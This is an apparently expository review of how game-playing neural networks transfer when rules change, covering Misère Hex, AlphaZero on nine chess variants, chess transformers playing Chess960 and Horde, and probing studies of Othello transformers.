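The network trained on 11×11 Hex won every game on the two larger boards without further training. But it lost every game of Misère Hex, which inverts the winning condition, on the same 11×11 board. Across all ten transfers to or from Misère Hex, the transferred networks lost all 3,000 games.

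A network that scores 0% may be playing well for the old goal, or it may just be playing badly. The 19×19 Hex network also lost every game on 11×11, where the goal had not changed, and a random player would probably have done no better. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the 11×11 network's score, though, because it plays ordinary Hex well on the same board. Game records could be used to test this by checking whether the network connected its own sides sooner than a random player would.

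The search counted a connection as a loss, but this probably affected its choice of moves only late in the game. Lagarias and Sleator prove in *Who Wins Misère Hex?* that the losing side can always delay defeat until every cell is full. An 11×11 game can therefore last 121 moves, and for most of the game a search of 800 simulations will stop at unfinished positions. It evaluates those positions with a value head that rates progress towards a connection as good.

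Reversing the sign of the value head, like Kuhlmann and Stone's 100 − V, might help, but Lagarias and Sleator's theorem shows that it is not always correct. With perfect play and no option to swap sides, the first player wins ordinary Hex on every board, but wins Misère Hex only if the number of cells per side is even. If it is odd, the second player wins. Reversing a correct Hex value therefore gives the correct Misère value for an empty 11×11 board but the wrong one for an empty 10×10 board.

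Other changes to the winning condition don't reverse the goal. In Broken Line, a player wins by completing a diagonal row. A network moved from a required length of three to four on the same board won 5.67% of the time, and one moved from four to three won 19.33%. Networks moved between lengths five and six scored close to 50% in both directions, but this may be weak evidence about transfer. After fine-tuning, all twelve Broken Line transfers scored between 46% and 51%, so most games may have been draws, or wins for whichever side moved first.

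### Weak opponents on large boards

The perfect scores on large Hex boards overstate how well the networks transfer. Every network trained for 20 hours, but a large board slows down both the network and the game software, and its games last longer. A 19×19 network therefore went through fewer rounds of training than an 11×11 network, so the transferred networks were playing against opponents that had learned less.

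The scores fit this explanation. The 7×7 Hex network won only 14.67% of its games on 11×11, but 76.67% on 13×13 and 91.67% on 19×19. A network is unlikely to play better as the board gets further from its training size, so its opponents were probably getting worse.

Gao, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex*, used an opponent that does not have this problem. They trained a network on games that an existing program, MoHex 2.0, had played against itself on 9×9 boards. Without further training, the network combined with MoHex's search beat the original MoHex 2.0 in 72.8% of games on 9×9, 65.7% on 11×11 and 54.1% on 13×13. A network trained on 13×13 games won 74.9% on that board. So skill from a small board carries over to a larger one, but less of it does as the difference in size grows.

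Cazenave and colleagues trained a Hex network on a 13×13 board and found it "immediately strong" on 19×19. After some fine-tuning on the larger board, it beat the top-rated human player on the game site LittleGolem.

The most striking transfer between different games has the same weakness as the Hex scores. A network trained on Minishogi, a version of shogi on a five-by-five board, won 97% of its games at full shogi without further training. But a network trained on Hasami Shogi won 52.67%, even though that game teaches very little about shogi, since each player has only one type of piece and captured pieces never return to play. The opponent must have been poor if it could only break even against that network. After fine-tuning, the Minishogi network's score fell to 86.67%, and to 65.33% when Soemers and colleagues gave both players networks of the same width.

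### Move suggestions and value estimates

A win rate measures the whole program, so it does not show whether a failure comes from the policy head or the value head. In Misère Hex both are presumably wrong, since the policy head gives high probability to moves that help to connect and the value head gives high scores to the resulting positions.

In ordinary Hex, Gao and colleagues used a network with a policy head and a head that estimates the value of each move. They had again trained it on 9×9 games. To separate the two heads, they ignored the value estimates in one set of matches and judged positions by MoHex's own method, which quickly plays each game to the end using known patterns of stones.

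| Board | Policy and value heads | Policy head only |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| 11×11 | 65.7% | 70.7% |
| 13×13 | 54.1% | 63.5% |

The network did better with its value estimates than without them on the board it was trained on, but worse with them on larger boards, although the goal was the same. Gao and colleagues conclude that the policy head seems to transfer more robustly to larger boards. Good local moves may look much the same on any board, whereas a value estimate depends on the whole position. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages the value head, because MoHex's playouts were tuned mostly on 13×13 games. The value head also works differently from the pooled value head that Soemers and colleagues used.

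The same method would work for Misère Hex. A researcher could keep the old policy head and either replace the value head with playouts scored under the new rules or reverse the value head's sign. If the network then won games without further training, the result would show how much of the failure comes from the old evaluation.

### New shapes and new connections

In Breakthrough, players race to get a piece to the far side of the board. Soemers and colleagues moved networks between square and hexagonal boards, which also changes the directions a piece can move. The goal stayed the same, but no network won more than 2.67% of its games before further training.

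After fine-tuning, however, all nine networks moved from a hexagonal board to a square one scored above 50%, and one reached 95.33%. A failed zero-shot transfer is therefore poor evidence that the old network contains nothing useful.

Networks trained on Diagonal Hex transfer less well to ordinary Hex. Players of Diagonal Hex also connect opposite sides, but two cells count as connected only if they lie diagonally, with a single cell edge running between their nearest corners. A chain of adjacent cells, which would be connected in ordinary Hex, doesn't count. Before fine-tuning, networks trained on Diagonal Hex lost every game of ordinary Hex except on 19×19, where the opponent was weak. Many still lost after fine-tuning, and those from 13×13 and 19×19 Diagonal Hex won no games on 13×13 Hex. Every network from a smaller ordinary Hex board won all or nearly all of its games there after fine-tuning.

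Soemers and colleagues suggest two explanations. The rules of connection may be too different, or the value head may be the problem, because ties are common in some variants of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. If most training games are tied, a value head can reduce its error by predicting a result near zero for almost every position. In Hex, such a head would give the search little information about which positions are better, and the self-play games at the start of fine-tuning would be poor training examples. Resetting the final layers might fix this, but the study reports resets only for variants of the same game.

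Some of these scores also vary a lot between runs. Soemers and colleagues repeated the Diagonal Hex transfers after adjusting the width of the networks to make the matches fairer. Networks for Hex and Diagonal Hex already have the same number of weights, so the adjustment should have made no difference. But the score for moving from 11×11 Diagonal Hex to 11×11 Hex was 6.33% in one set of runs and 42.33% in the other. The two scores of 0% on 13×13 did not change.

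It is risky to read much into any single score after fine-tuning. The score for transfer from Misère Hex to 19×19 Hex rose from 21.67% to 84% when the final layers were reset. The old final layers may have been hurting performance, or the difference may be due to luck.

### Useful features under a wrong evaluation

The transfers from small Hex boards to Misère Hex are more consistent. The 9×9 and 11×11 networks' win rates rose from 0% before training on Misère Hex to at least 93% afterward, with or without the reset. Their opponent had also trained on Misère Hex for 20 hours but started from random weights, so something in the old networks must have helped.

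The explanation may be the same as for McEwan and Thielscher's inverted Breakthrough, namely that earlier layers detect facts relevant to both games. In Hex, these could include which stones form a chain, how close each side is to connecting, and which empty cells are dead, meaning that they cannot affect who connects, whichever player fills them. Recognizing dead cells is useful in both games, because a move there wastes a turn in ordinary Hex but should often be a good move in Misère Hex, where it is a safe way to avoid extending one's own chain.

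Some features, such as the bridge, would carry over less neatly. Two stones form a bridge if two empty cells link them, so that if the opponent takes one cell, the owner can connect the stones by taking the other. This guarantees a connection only if the owner wants to make it, which is usually not the case in Misère Hex.

Soemers and colleagues also moved the Diagonal Hex networks to Misère Hex, with the same 20 hours of earlier training, 20 hours of fine-tuning, and opponent. None of these networks scored above 53.33% in either set of runs. Earlier training on a connection game was therefore not enough to produce the advantage of the 9×9 and 11×11 networks, which probably came from something specific to ordinary Hex connections. The mismatch in ties might also have held the Diagonal Hex networks back.

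Transfer from the 19×19 Hex network to Misère Hex failed both times, with 3.33% and 0.67%. This may be partly because the network had learned less to begin with, but that does not fully explain the failure, since the same network reached 44.67% after fine-tuning on ordinary 11×11 Hex. Its features may have been too poor to be useful, while its evaluation was strong enough to steer the early self-play games in the wrong direction. However, resetting the final layers did not help, which suggests that those layers were not the only cause.

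A more direct test would freeze the earlier layers of the 11×11 Hex network and train only its final layers on Misère Hex. Every layer could change in the published runs, so even the results after a reset do not show that the old features survived. If the partly frozen network learned to play well, the features it needed must already have been in the frozen layers. A network with random frozen layers would show how much the final layers can learn without features learned from Hex.

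In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) looked for particular concepts inside an AlphaZero-style network trained on 9×9 Hex. For each of nine concepts, including bridges and dead cells, they generated 2,500 boards that contained it and similar boards that lacked it. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to use a single layer's activity to tell the two groups apart. As a control, they scrambled the cell positions in the same way on every board, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns. The probes did better on the unscrambled boards, so the network represents these concepts in a form that a linear classifier can easily detect.

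They also built positions that a player could win only by using a given concept. By the end of training, the program could use all the concepts that help a player connect. But they did not test whether the representations found by the probes cause the program's moves. For Misère Hex, a researcher could run the same probes before and after fine-tuning, then remove the activity that represents dead cells and see whether the network stops playing in those cells.

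## AlphaZero on nine chess variants: how far the right evaluation moves when one rule changes

When the Hex networks lost every game of Misère Hex, their scores reflected both how much the correct evaluation had changed and how badly the old one worked in its place. To isolate the change in the correct evaluation, a researcher can set aside the old network and train a new one from scratch on the new game. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) did this in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* for nine chess variants, each with one main rule change. They were looking for variants that people might enjoy playing, and their co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, had publicly promoted chess without castling.

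The researchers trained a separate network for each variant, with random starting weights, the same settings and a million training steps. The study measures how far a good evaluation moves when a rule changes. It does not test transfer, because no network carried anything over from classical chess. (The next section covers a chess network that plays variants without retraining.) The researchers had no other strong players of these variants to test AlphaZero against, so they assumed that it played all of them about equally well.

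### The nine variants

| Variant | Rule change | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| No-castling | Nobody may castle | Dynamics |
| No-castling (10) | Nobody may castle in the first ten moves | Dynamics |
| Pawn one square | Pawns lose their opening double step | Dynamics |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | Dynamics |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | Dynamics |
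| Pawn-back | Pawns may step back one square, as far as their starting rank | Dynamics |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step one square sideways | Dynamics |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | Dynamics |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins | Winning condition |

Stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Classical chess counts it as a draw, but this variant counts it as a win for the player who forces it. For example, two knights and a king can't force checkmate against a lone king, but under the new rule they can win by stalemate.

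Pawn-back and Pawn-sideways also slightly change the draw rule. In classical chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Pawns that can move back and forth could postpone that draw forever, so in these two variants some or all pawn moves no longer restart the count.

### Estimating piece values from results

Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero starts without these values, and its value head gives only one number for a whole position, so Tomašev and colleagues estimated piece values from the results of its games.

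They first had AlphaZero play 10,000 games against itself in each variant, at about one second per move. To make the games differ, it chose the first 20 plies partly at random (a ply is one move by one player). For each position in their sample, they subtracted the opponent's number of pawns from the number belonging to the player to move, and did the same for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They then predicted the result from these five differences:

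g = tanh(w₀ + w_P·d_P + w_N·d_N + w_B·d_B + w_R·d_R + w_Q·d_Q)

Each d is a difference in piece counts and each w is a weight. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The researchers adjusted the weights to minimize the average of (z − g)², where z is the result of the game. They then divided every weight by the pawn's, so a pawn is always worth 1. The classical values come first, followed by the variants in order from the highest knight value to the lowest.

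| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No-castling (10) | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Self-capture | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| No-castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawn one square | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Semi-torpedo | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Pawn-back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
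| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Piece values change most where pawns gain new moves. Pawns can make double steps from more squares in Torpedo than in Semi-torpedo, and the other pieces lose more value relative to pawns in Torpedo. This pattern is so regular that it probably didn't arise by chance in training.

Much of the change could come from the pawn alone. If a Pawn-sideways pawn is worth 1.65 classical pawns, then the knight is worth 2.97, the bishop 3.27, the rook 4.93 and the queen 9.77, all close to their classical values except the rook. A factor of 1.35 gives the same result for Torpedo. A program with a simple table of piece values could therefore correct most of its error in these variants by changing only the pawn's value.

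### Winning a knight for two pawns

Suppose a player can win a knight by giving up two pawns. By the classical values, this gains 3.05 − 2 = 1.05 pawns. In Pawn-sideways it loses 0.20, because the knight is worth only 1.80. A program that kept its classical values would make the exchange and end up slightly worse off.

The loss of 0.20 is small, and the published values have no error margins, so the drop of 1.25 pawns is more certain than the exact result. But AlphaZero's play supports that result. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), the study's later version, reports that in Pawn-sideways the program often favours giving up a knight or bishop for two pawns, normally a bad trade in classical chess. Torpedo reverses the value of a different exchange. Winning a rook for a knight and two pawns gains 0.58 in classical chess but loses 0.67 in Torpedo.

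Checkmate still wins in both variants, so the goal is unchanged. Material has only instrumental value, meaning it is worth having because it helps a player win. In Self-capture chess, AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen, mostly when it didn't need to and was already winning.

*Comments on piece values*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes a more direct test. Its author gave the chess program Stockfish a completely random evaluation but left its search alone, so nothing in the evaluation favoured keeping pieces. Extra pieces still helped the program win. A similar fit to the results valued a queen at 5.09 pawns, a rook at 3.56, a bishop at 2.18 and a knight at 1.83, which is the right order even though the sizes are off.

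An agent with the wrong goal, such as gaining material for its own sake, might keep trading two pawns for a knight in Pawn-sideways even after learning that this loses games.

Changing the goal can make material harmful. In Antichess, a player wins by having no legal move left, usually because they have lost all their pieces. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, estimated its piece values from human games on Lichess, using a similar fit that also allows for the players' ratings. These are the values in rating points:

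| Game | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 68 | 195 | 214 | 311 | 650 |
| Antichess | −49 | −38 | −58 | −51 | −67 |

Reversing the classical values, as in Kuhlmann and Stone's 100 − V, would give the right signs here but the wrong sizes. It would make a queen nearly ten times as bad to have as a pawn, whereas Pav found it only about 1.4 times as bad. Even the signs hold only on average, since an extra rook is worth about −95 points between plies 20 and 30 but +98 points after ply 90. Antichess also makes captures compulsory and lets players capture kings, so the new goal is not the only cause of these differences.

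### Draws and White's advantage

Tomašev and colleagues also had AlphaZero play 1,000 slower games of each variant, at about one minute per move. White's expected score below is the share of games White won plus half the share drawn.

| Variant | Draws, 1 second | Draws, 1 minute | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 88.2% | 97.9% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
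| No-castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No-castling (10) | 90.0% | 98.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | 88.9% | 98.8% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate=win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Self-capture | 87.8% | 98.1% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Pawn-back | 91.6% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Semi-torpedo | 81.0% | 96.4% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Torpedo | 71.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Pawn-sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 52.8% | 50.5% |

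Pawn-sideways has by far the largest change in piece values but almost the same draw rate as classical chess. In No-castling, piece values barely change, but the game becomes more decisive because kings have more trouble reaching safety. So even when piece values stay similar, the rest of an old evaluation may not work.

Stalemate=win is the only variant with a new winning condition, and it is one of the mildest. Kramnik thinks it hardly affects openings and middlegames, because a defender can almost always hold a draw without stalemate. The rule changes the result of a few endings, whereas misère Hex reversed the result of every game. How much a new winning condition damages a learned evaluation seems to depend on how many positions change their result, and in which direction.

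### Openings

The network's policy head also learned different openings. It gives a 38% probability to moving the queen's pawn two squares on the first move in classical chess, and 66% in Torpedo. In Pawn one square, it gives a total of 60% to four one-square pawn moves that together get 13% in classical chess.

Some of these differences may be due to chance in training. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, the classical network strongly favoured a reply called the Berlin Defence. But *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports four training runs under identical classical rules, and only two gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and favoured a pawn move. Training a second network for each variant would have helped to separate the effect of the rules from chance. In No-castling, though, the rules clearly matter, because White's main answer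 to the Berlin is to castle.

Tomašev and colleagues also started 1,000 fast games from each of several fixed openings. Two of them show that a rule change can push evaluations in opposite directions:

| Opening | White's wins, Classical | White's wins, Pawn-sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Chigorin Defence | 197 | 720 |
| Dutch Defence | 218 | 139 |

Sideways pawn moves make the Chigorin Defence much worse for Black but make the Dutch Defence easier to hold, so no single correction to the old evaluation could fix both. AlphaZero always played the move it rated best, and the 1,000 games differed only because of small timing effects in its search, so they are not independent evidence. The counts mostly describe one main line of play from each opening.

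In one comparison, the researchers did apply the classical network to the variants. They took positions from each variant's openings and asked how many more moves a player with the classical network's preferences would have to consider in order to include the variant network's choices. By ply 20, Pawn-sideways required the most additional moves and Stalemate=win the fewest. This is some evidence about which move suggestions would carry over, but the classical network played no games under the new rules.

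### The same pieces valued by other methods

Independent estimates of piece values exist for classical chess. *Finding the value of pieces*, an earlier Lichess post by the person who created the random-evaluation test, uses games played by Fairy-Stockfish, a program for chess variants. Pav also ran a second experiment, in which he removed pieces from the starting position and had Stockfish play itself.

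| Games used | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero self-play | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Fairy-Stockfish | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| Humans on Lichess | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Stockfish with pieces removed | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

The first three agree well except on the rook, where they differ by about as much as AlphaZero's estimates do between classical chess and Stalemate=win. The last gives the queen in classical chess a lower value in pawns than AlphaZero gives it in Pawn-sideways. Values from different methods are therefore hard to compare across variants, and small differences within AlphaZero's table may not mean much.

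The estimates disagree partly because positions in the middle of an exchange can distort the fit, since a player who has just taken a knight may be about to lose one. When Pav removed positions in which the next move was a capture, the knight's estimated value rose from about 2.4 pawns to 2.9 and the queen's from 8.0 to 9.6. Tomašev and colleagues don't mention such a filter.

The formula also adds up piece values without accounting for where the pieces stand or how they work together. *Comments on piece values* finds that having both bishops adds about half a pawn to their separate values, and that a rook is worth 4.01 pawns while more than half the pieces remain and 4.65 after that. A rule that leads to longer endgames could therefore raise the rook's average value without changing its value at any stage.

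The estimated piece values also depend on how AlphaZero plays. Its fast games contain more mistakes than its slow ones, and most of the fast games are draws, which provide little information about what an extra piece is worth. DeepMind's *AlphaZero: Shedding New Light on Chess, Shogi and Go* notes that the program seems to value material less than usual and to play for active pieces. If it often wins after giving up material, the fit will give that material a lower value. A player with a different style could produce different values under the same rules.

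Such differences can be large in Atomic chess, where each capture also destroys the capturing piece and any neighbouring pieces other than pawns. The queen is worth 5.57 pawns when estimated from Fairy-Stockfish's games and 10 when estimated from human games. In both sets of estimates, knights and bishops are worth fewer pawns than in classical chess. Droste and Fürnkranz had earlier used self-play to learn values for Atomic and two other variants, and also found them quite different from the classical ones.

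The Fairy-Stockfish post can't confirm the changes in Torpedo and Pawn-sideways, because classical chess is the only game it shares with the AlphaZero study. But Fairy-Stockfish now has neural networks for both variants, as Sadler (2025) explains in *Chess variants! Thousands of 'em!* Running the same fit on its games would show whether a knight is still worth less than two pawns in Pawn-sideways when a different program plays.

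## Transformers trained on chess and Othello: following the new rules without adapting the strategy

Tomašev and colleagues trained a new AlphaZero network for every chess variant. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) instead took a transformer that had seen only ordinary chess and had it play variants without retraining it. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models.

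The network reads a position and picks a move without looking ahead. It learned by behaviour cloning, which means copying an expert's choices, in this case Stockfish's, so it never received a reward for winning.

Mészáros and colleagues use two measures of the network's play in unfamiliar positions. Rule extrapolation is the share of its moves that are legal. Strategy adaptation is the quality of those moves. They judge quality by comparing the moves with Stockfish's choices and by testing the network on puzzles and in full games.

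### Legal moves in strange positions

The network has about 270 million parameters, or adjustable weights. It was trained on about 525 million positions from Lichess games. For each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, and the network learned to predict the move with the highest score. It reads the position as a line of text and assigns probabilities to 1,968 possible moves, without being restricted to legal ones.

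Before training, the researchers removed the positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They used positions of this kind as tests, along with shuffled starting positions. In the most extreme test, White had two to four rooks and up to 15 knights.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three |
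|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

In the puzzles with promoted pieces, the network made four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their own king. But none of these tests changes how a piece moves, so they show that the network can apply the old rules to new positions, which is easier than learning a new rule.

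The figures for move quality are harder to compare, because a puzzle usually has one good move while a starting position has several. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, the network chose one of Stockfish's top ten first moves 88.8% of the time. But a random legal move would be in the top ten at least half the time, since there are at most 20 legal first moves.

In 72% of the 959 Chess960 starting positions, the network's first move was to advance a pawn two squares to d4 or c4. Stockfish chose one of these moves in only 28% of the positions and varied its play much more. The network seems to have kept playing its usual openings even when the pieces behind the pawns had changed places.

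A chess model that almost always plays legal moves in ordinary games can also break the rules often when an opponent tries to make it do so. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained chess transformers that read a list of moves instead of a position. Those with the most training data played legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. The researchers then tested the models against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in just under 40% of these games, and in 86% when each game began with 30 random moves by each player. Mészáros and colleagues' network has an easier task because it does not have to work out where the pieces are.

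General-purpose language models have had more trouble making legal moves. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning made illegal moves in 0.2% of well-known opening positions but in 51.6% of positions with randomly placed pieces. GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned for longer.

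### Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play full games against Stockfish at its weakest levels, 0 to 4 out of 20. In Horde, the second variant, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white pawn and promoted piece. Ordinary Stockfish can't play for that goal, so the researchers used Fairy-Stockfish for those games.

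| Game | Place among six players | Score | Legal moves | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3rd | 61% | 99.92% | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% | 99.36% | 1571 |
| Horde | 6th | 15% | 95.96% | 1178 |

In ordinary chess, the network finished just behind Stockfish level 3. In Chess960, it fell behind levels 1 and 2, even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. The shuffled start therefore weakened the network's play well after the opening. Stockfish searches for a good move in either game, so it depends less on familiar positions.

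Some of the losses in Horde may be due to illegal moves. If errors were independent, a network that makes legal moves 95.96% of the time would play 40 moves without an illegal one in about 19% of games, compared with 97% at the legality rate for ordinary chess.

The network won 31 of its 250 Horde games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The study's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) Black was the easier side, winning 61% of the games that the Fairy-Stockfish levels played against each other. Mészáros and colleagues take the network's better result as Black as a sign that it adapted to the new goal, since it had learned that captures are good, but captures are usually good in ordinary chess too.

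The changed goal can't be the only reason for the poor results, because the network also did badly as White, whose goal is still checkmate. Gu and Yuan, in *EngineLab*, give some idea of how much strategy has to change between variants. They ran tournaments between programs that weighted 11 strategic features differently. Six of the features helped in some of the seven chess variants tested and hurt in others.

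The later conference version of the chess study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, has a more cautious title and describes the network's strategic reasoning as "more limited" than its grasp of the rules.

### One pawn left

A made-up position shows how a good move in ordinary chess can fail in Horde. White has a single pawn on a7, one step from promotion. Black has a king on g7 and a rook on h8, and it is Black's turn.

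If White also had a king on g2, this would be an ordinary endgame. Black could move the rook to a8, directly in front of the pawn, and capture the pawn on the next move, because the white king is too far away to defend it. Black would then have a king and rook against a lone king, which is enough to force checkmate.

In Horde, White has no king. Once the rook is on a8, it blocks White's only pawn, and White has no legal move. This is stalemate, and the Chess.com guide *Horde Chess* lists stalemate as a draw. Black should have made a quiet move instead, such as king to f7. White would then have to promote the pawn on a8, and Black would win by capturing White's last piece with the rook.

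Moving the rook to a8 is legal in both ordinary chess and Horde. A player who has learned only ordinary chess has good reason to choose it, because stopping and winning the pawn is a step towards checkmate. In Horde, however, Black needs the pawn to keep moving.

### Human opponents and stated rules

On Lichess, where the network played both people and programs, its ratings for ordinary chess and Chess960 were almost the same. It was rated above 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960, but only 8.4% in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a shuffled start also hurts people, because they too rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings.

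This is plausible, but the opponents differed too much for a clean comparison. Humans were the opponents in only 14% of the ordinary chess games counted here, compared with 57% of the Chess960 games. The average opponent was rated 1572 in ordinary chess and 2041 in Chess960. Each rating is based on 100 games, except the Horde rating, which is based on 50.

The network's input also describes the position but not the rules, so the missing white king was its main clue that it was playing Horde. Language models can be given new rules in words. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the rules of Atomic chess, in which captures destroy neighbouring pieces. They chose 200 positions where ordinary chess habits conflict with the new rule. The models' moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning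 probability as their moves in the same positions under ordinary rules.

*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* describes a recurring mistake in these games, in which the model correctly works out that a move fails under the new rule but plays it anyway. More reasoning reduced the losses, but they remained above the level in ordinary chess. So a model can correctly predict what a new rule does to a particular move and still choose moves as it did before.

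### One board for several kinds of Othello

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on several rule sets at once to see how a single network keeps them separate. In Othello, a player places a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour.

| Variant | Difference from ordinary Othello | What it alters |
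|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two end discs of a trapped line flip | Dynamics |
| DelFlank | Trapped discs disappear, a move must be next to one of the player's own discs, and the starting layout is different | Dynamics and board |
| Iago | The names of the squares are scrambled | Notation only |

Suppose a move traps four discs. In ordinary Othello all four flip, but in NoMidFlip the middle two keep their colour. From then on, the same sequence of moves produces different boards in the two games.

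Each network has eight layers and learned to predict the next move from the moves so far. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves for each variant, and the mixed networks trained on two variants together. Chawla and colleagues score the predictions with

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P is the true distribution of next moves, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives every move the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. A perfect prediction scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every network scored above 0.98 on every game it had trained on.

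The researchers then trained linear probes, like those in the Hex study, to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, held the player's disc, or held the opponent's disc. A probe corresponds to a direction in that activity, so they could compare the directions for different games. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The similarity between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Between ordinary Othello and DelFlank, it was about 0.67, rising above 0.90 in most layers after the best possible rotation. Rotation brings even shuffled probes to about 0.68, so some of that increase is weak evidence of a shared representation. For Iago, rotation raised the similarity from 0.03 to 0.98, apparently because the network had learned the same board under two sets of names.

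Chawla and colleagues tested whether the network uses these directions by adding them to its activity, as if a disc had flipped or disappeared, and checking whether its predicted moves changed to match. Probes trained on ordinary Othello worked almost as well on the other variants as probes trained on those variants. The network therefore seems to use a single internal representation of the board for several rule sets.

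Other studies make this less certain. Balogh and Jelasity found that board probes had little causal connection to their chess models' moves, but they probed only the last layer, whereas Chawla and colleagues intervened in all eight. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that even when the board recovered from an Othello network was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true board. A network trained to predict legal moves may keep only the information about the board that it needs for that task.

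### Where the network separates the rules

Many lists of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, so the network can't always identify the game from the moves. In the first four layers, a probe identified the game no better than a simple baseline that used only the list of moves. From layer 5 onward, the probe was about 90% accurate.

Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small part of the network. One component of layer 4 responds to squares where the disc differs between the two games, and one attention head in layer 5 passes that information on. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, those legal in ordinary Othello initially received 48% of the probability. Changing this pathway's activity in one direction raised that share to 68%, and changing it in the other direction lowered it to 1%.

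The network handles DelFlank differently. Out of 20 million DelFlank games, only about 19 would also be legal in ordinary Othello up to move 10. In these games, the network mostly tracks the ordinary board. At layer 5, probes read that board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Changing the activity at layer 5 did not make the network switch games, but changing it at layer 2 did, and raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%.

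A network can therefore learn two sets of dynamics and switch between them, at least when it has trained on 20 million games of each. Chawla and colleagues did not test the network on rules it had never seen, and they trained each network only once.

### What copying moves can show about goals

The Othello networks were trained on random games, where every legal move is equally likely, so their training did not reward learning which moves win. They therefore have no strategy that a rule change could make outdated.

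The chess network is a less clear case. Stockfish chose the training moves to win, so the network copies moves that tend to lead to checkmate. It may have learned to recognise progress towards checkmate, or it may have learned many separate links between types of position and moves. Either would produce good moves in ordinary chess and bad ones in Horde. Calling the Horde losses goal misgeneralization would assume that the network has a goal.

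Balogh and Jelasity point out that training on strong games gives a network no signal to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, because strong players avoid both. They also trained networks to predict every legal move, which removes this problem, but these networks don't learn which moves are good.

As with Misère Hex, a researcher could keep the old move suggestions and add a search that scores finished games by the new rules. If the program then played Horde well as Black, the network had lacked only a way to check its suggestions against the new goal.

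### The pattern-matching objection

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, argues that pattern-matching explains much of the success of chess-trained language models on benchmarks. To show how little a high score requires, he trained KinGPT, a model with only 25 million parameters, on positions paired with their best moves. Its strongest version learned almost entirely from chess puzzles.

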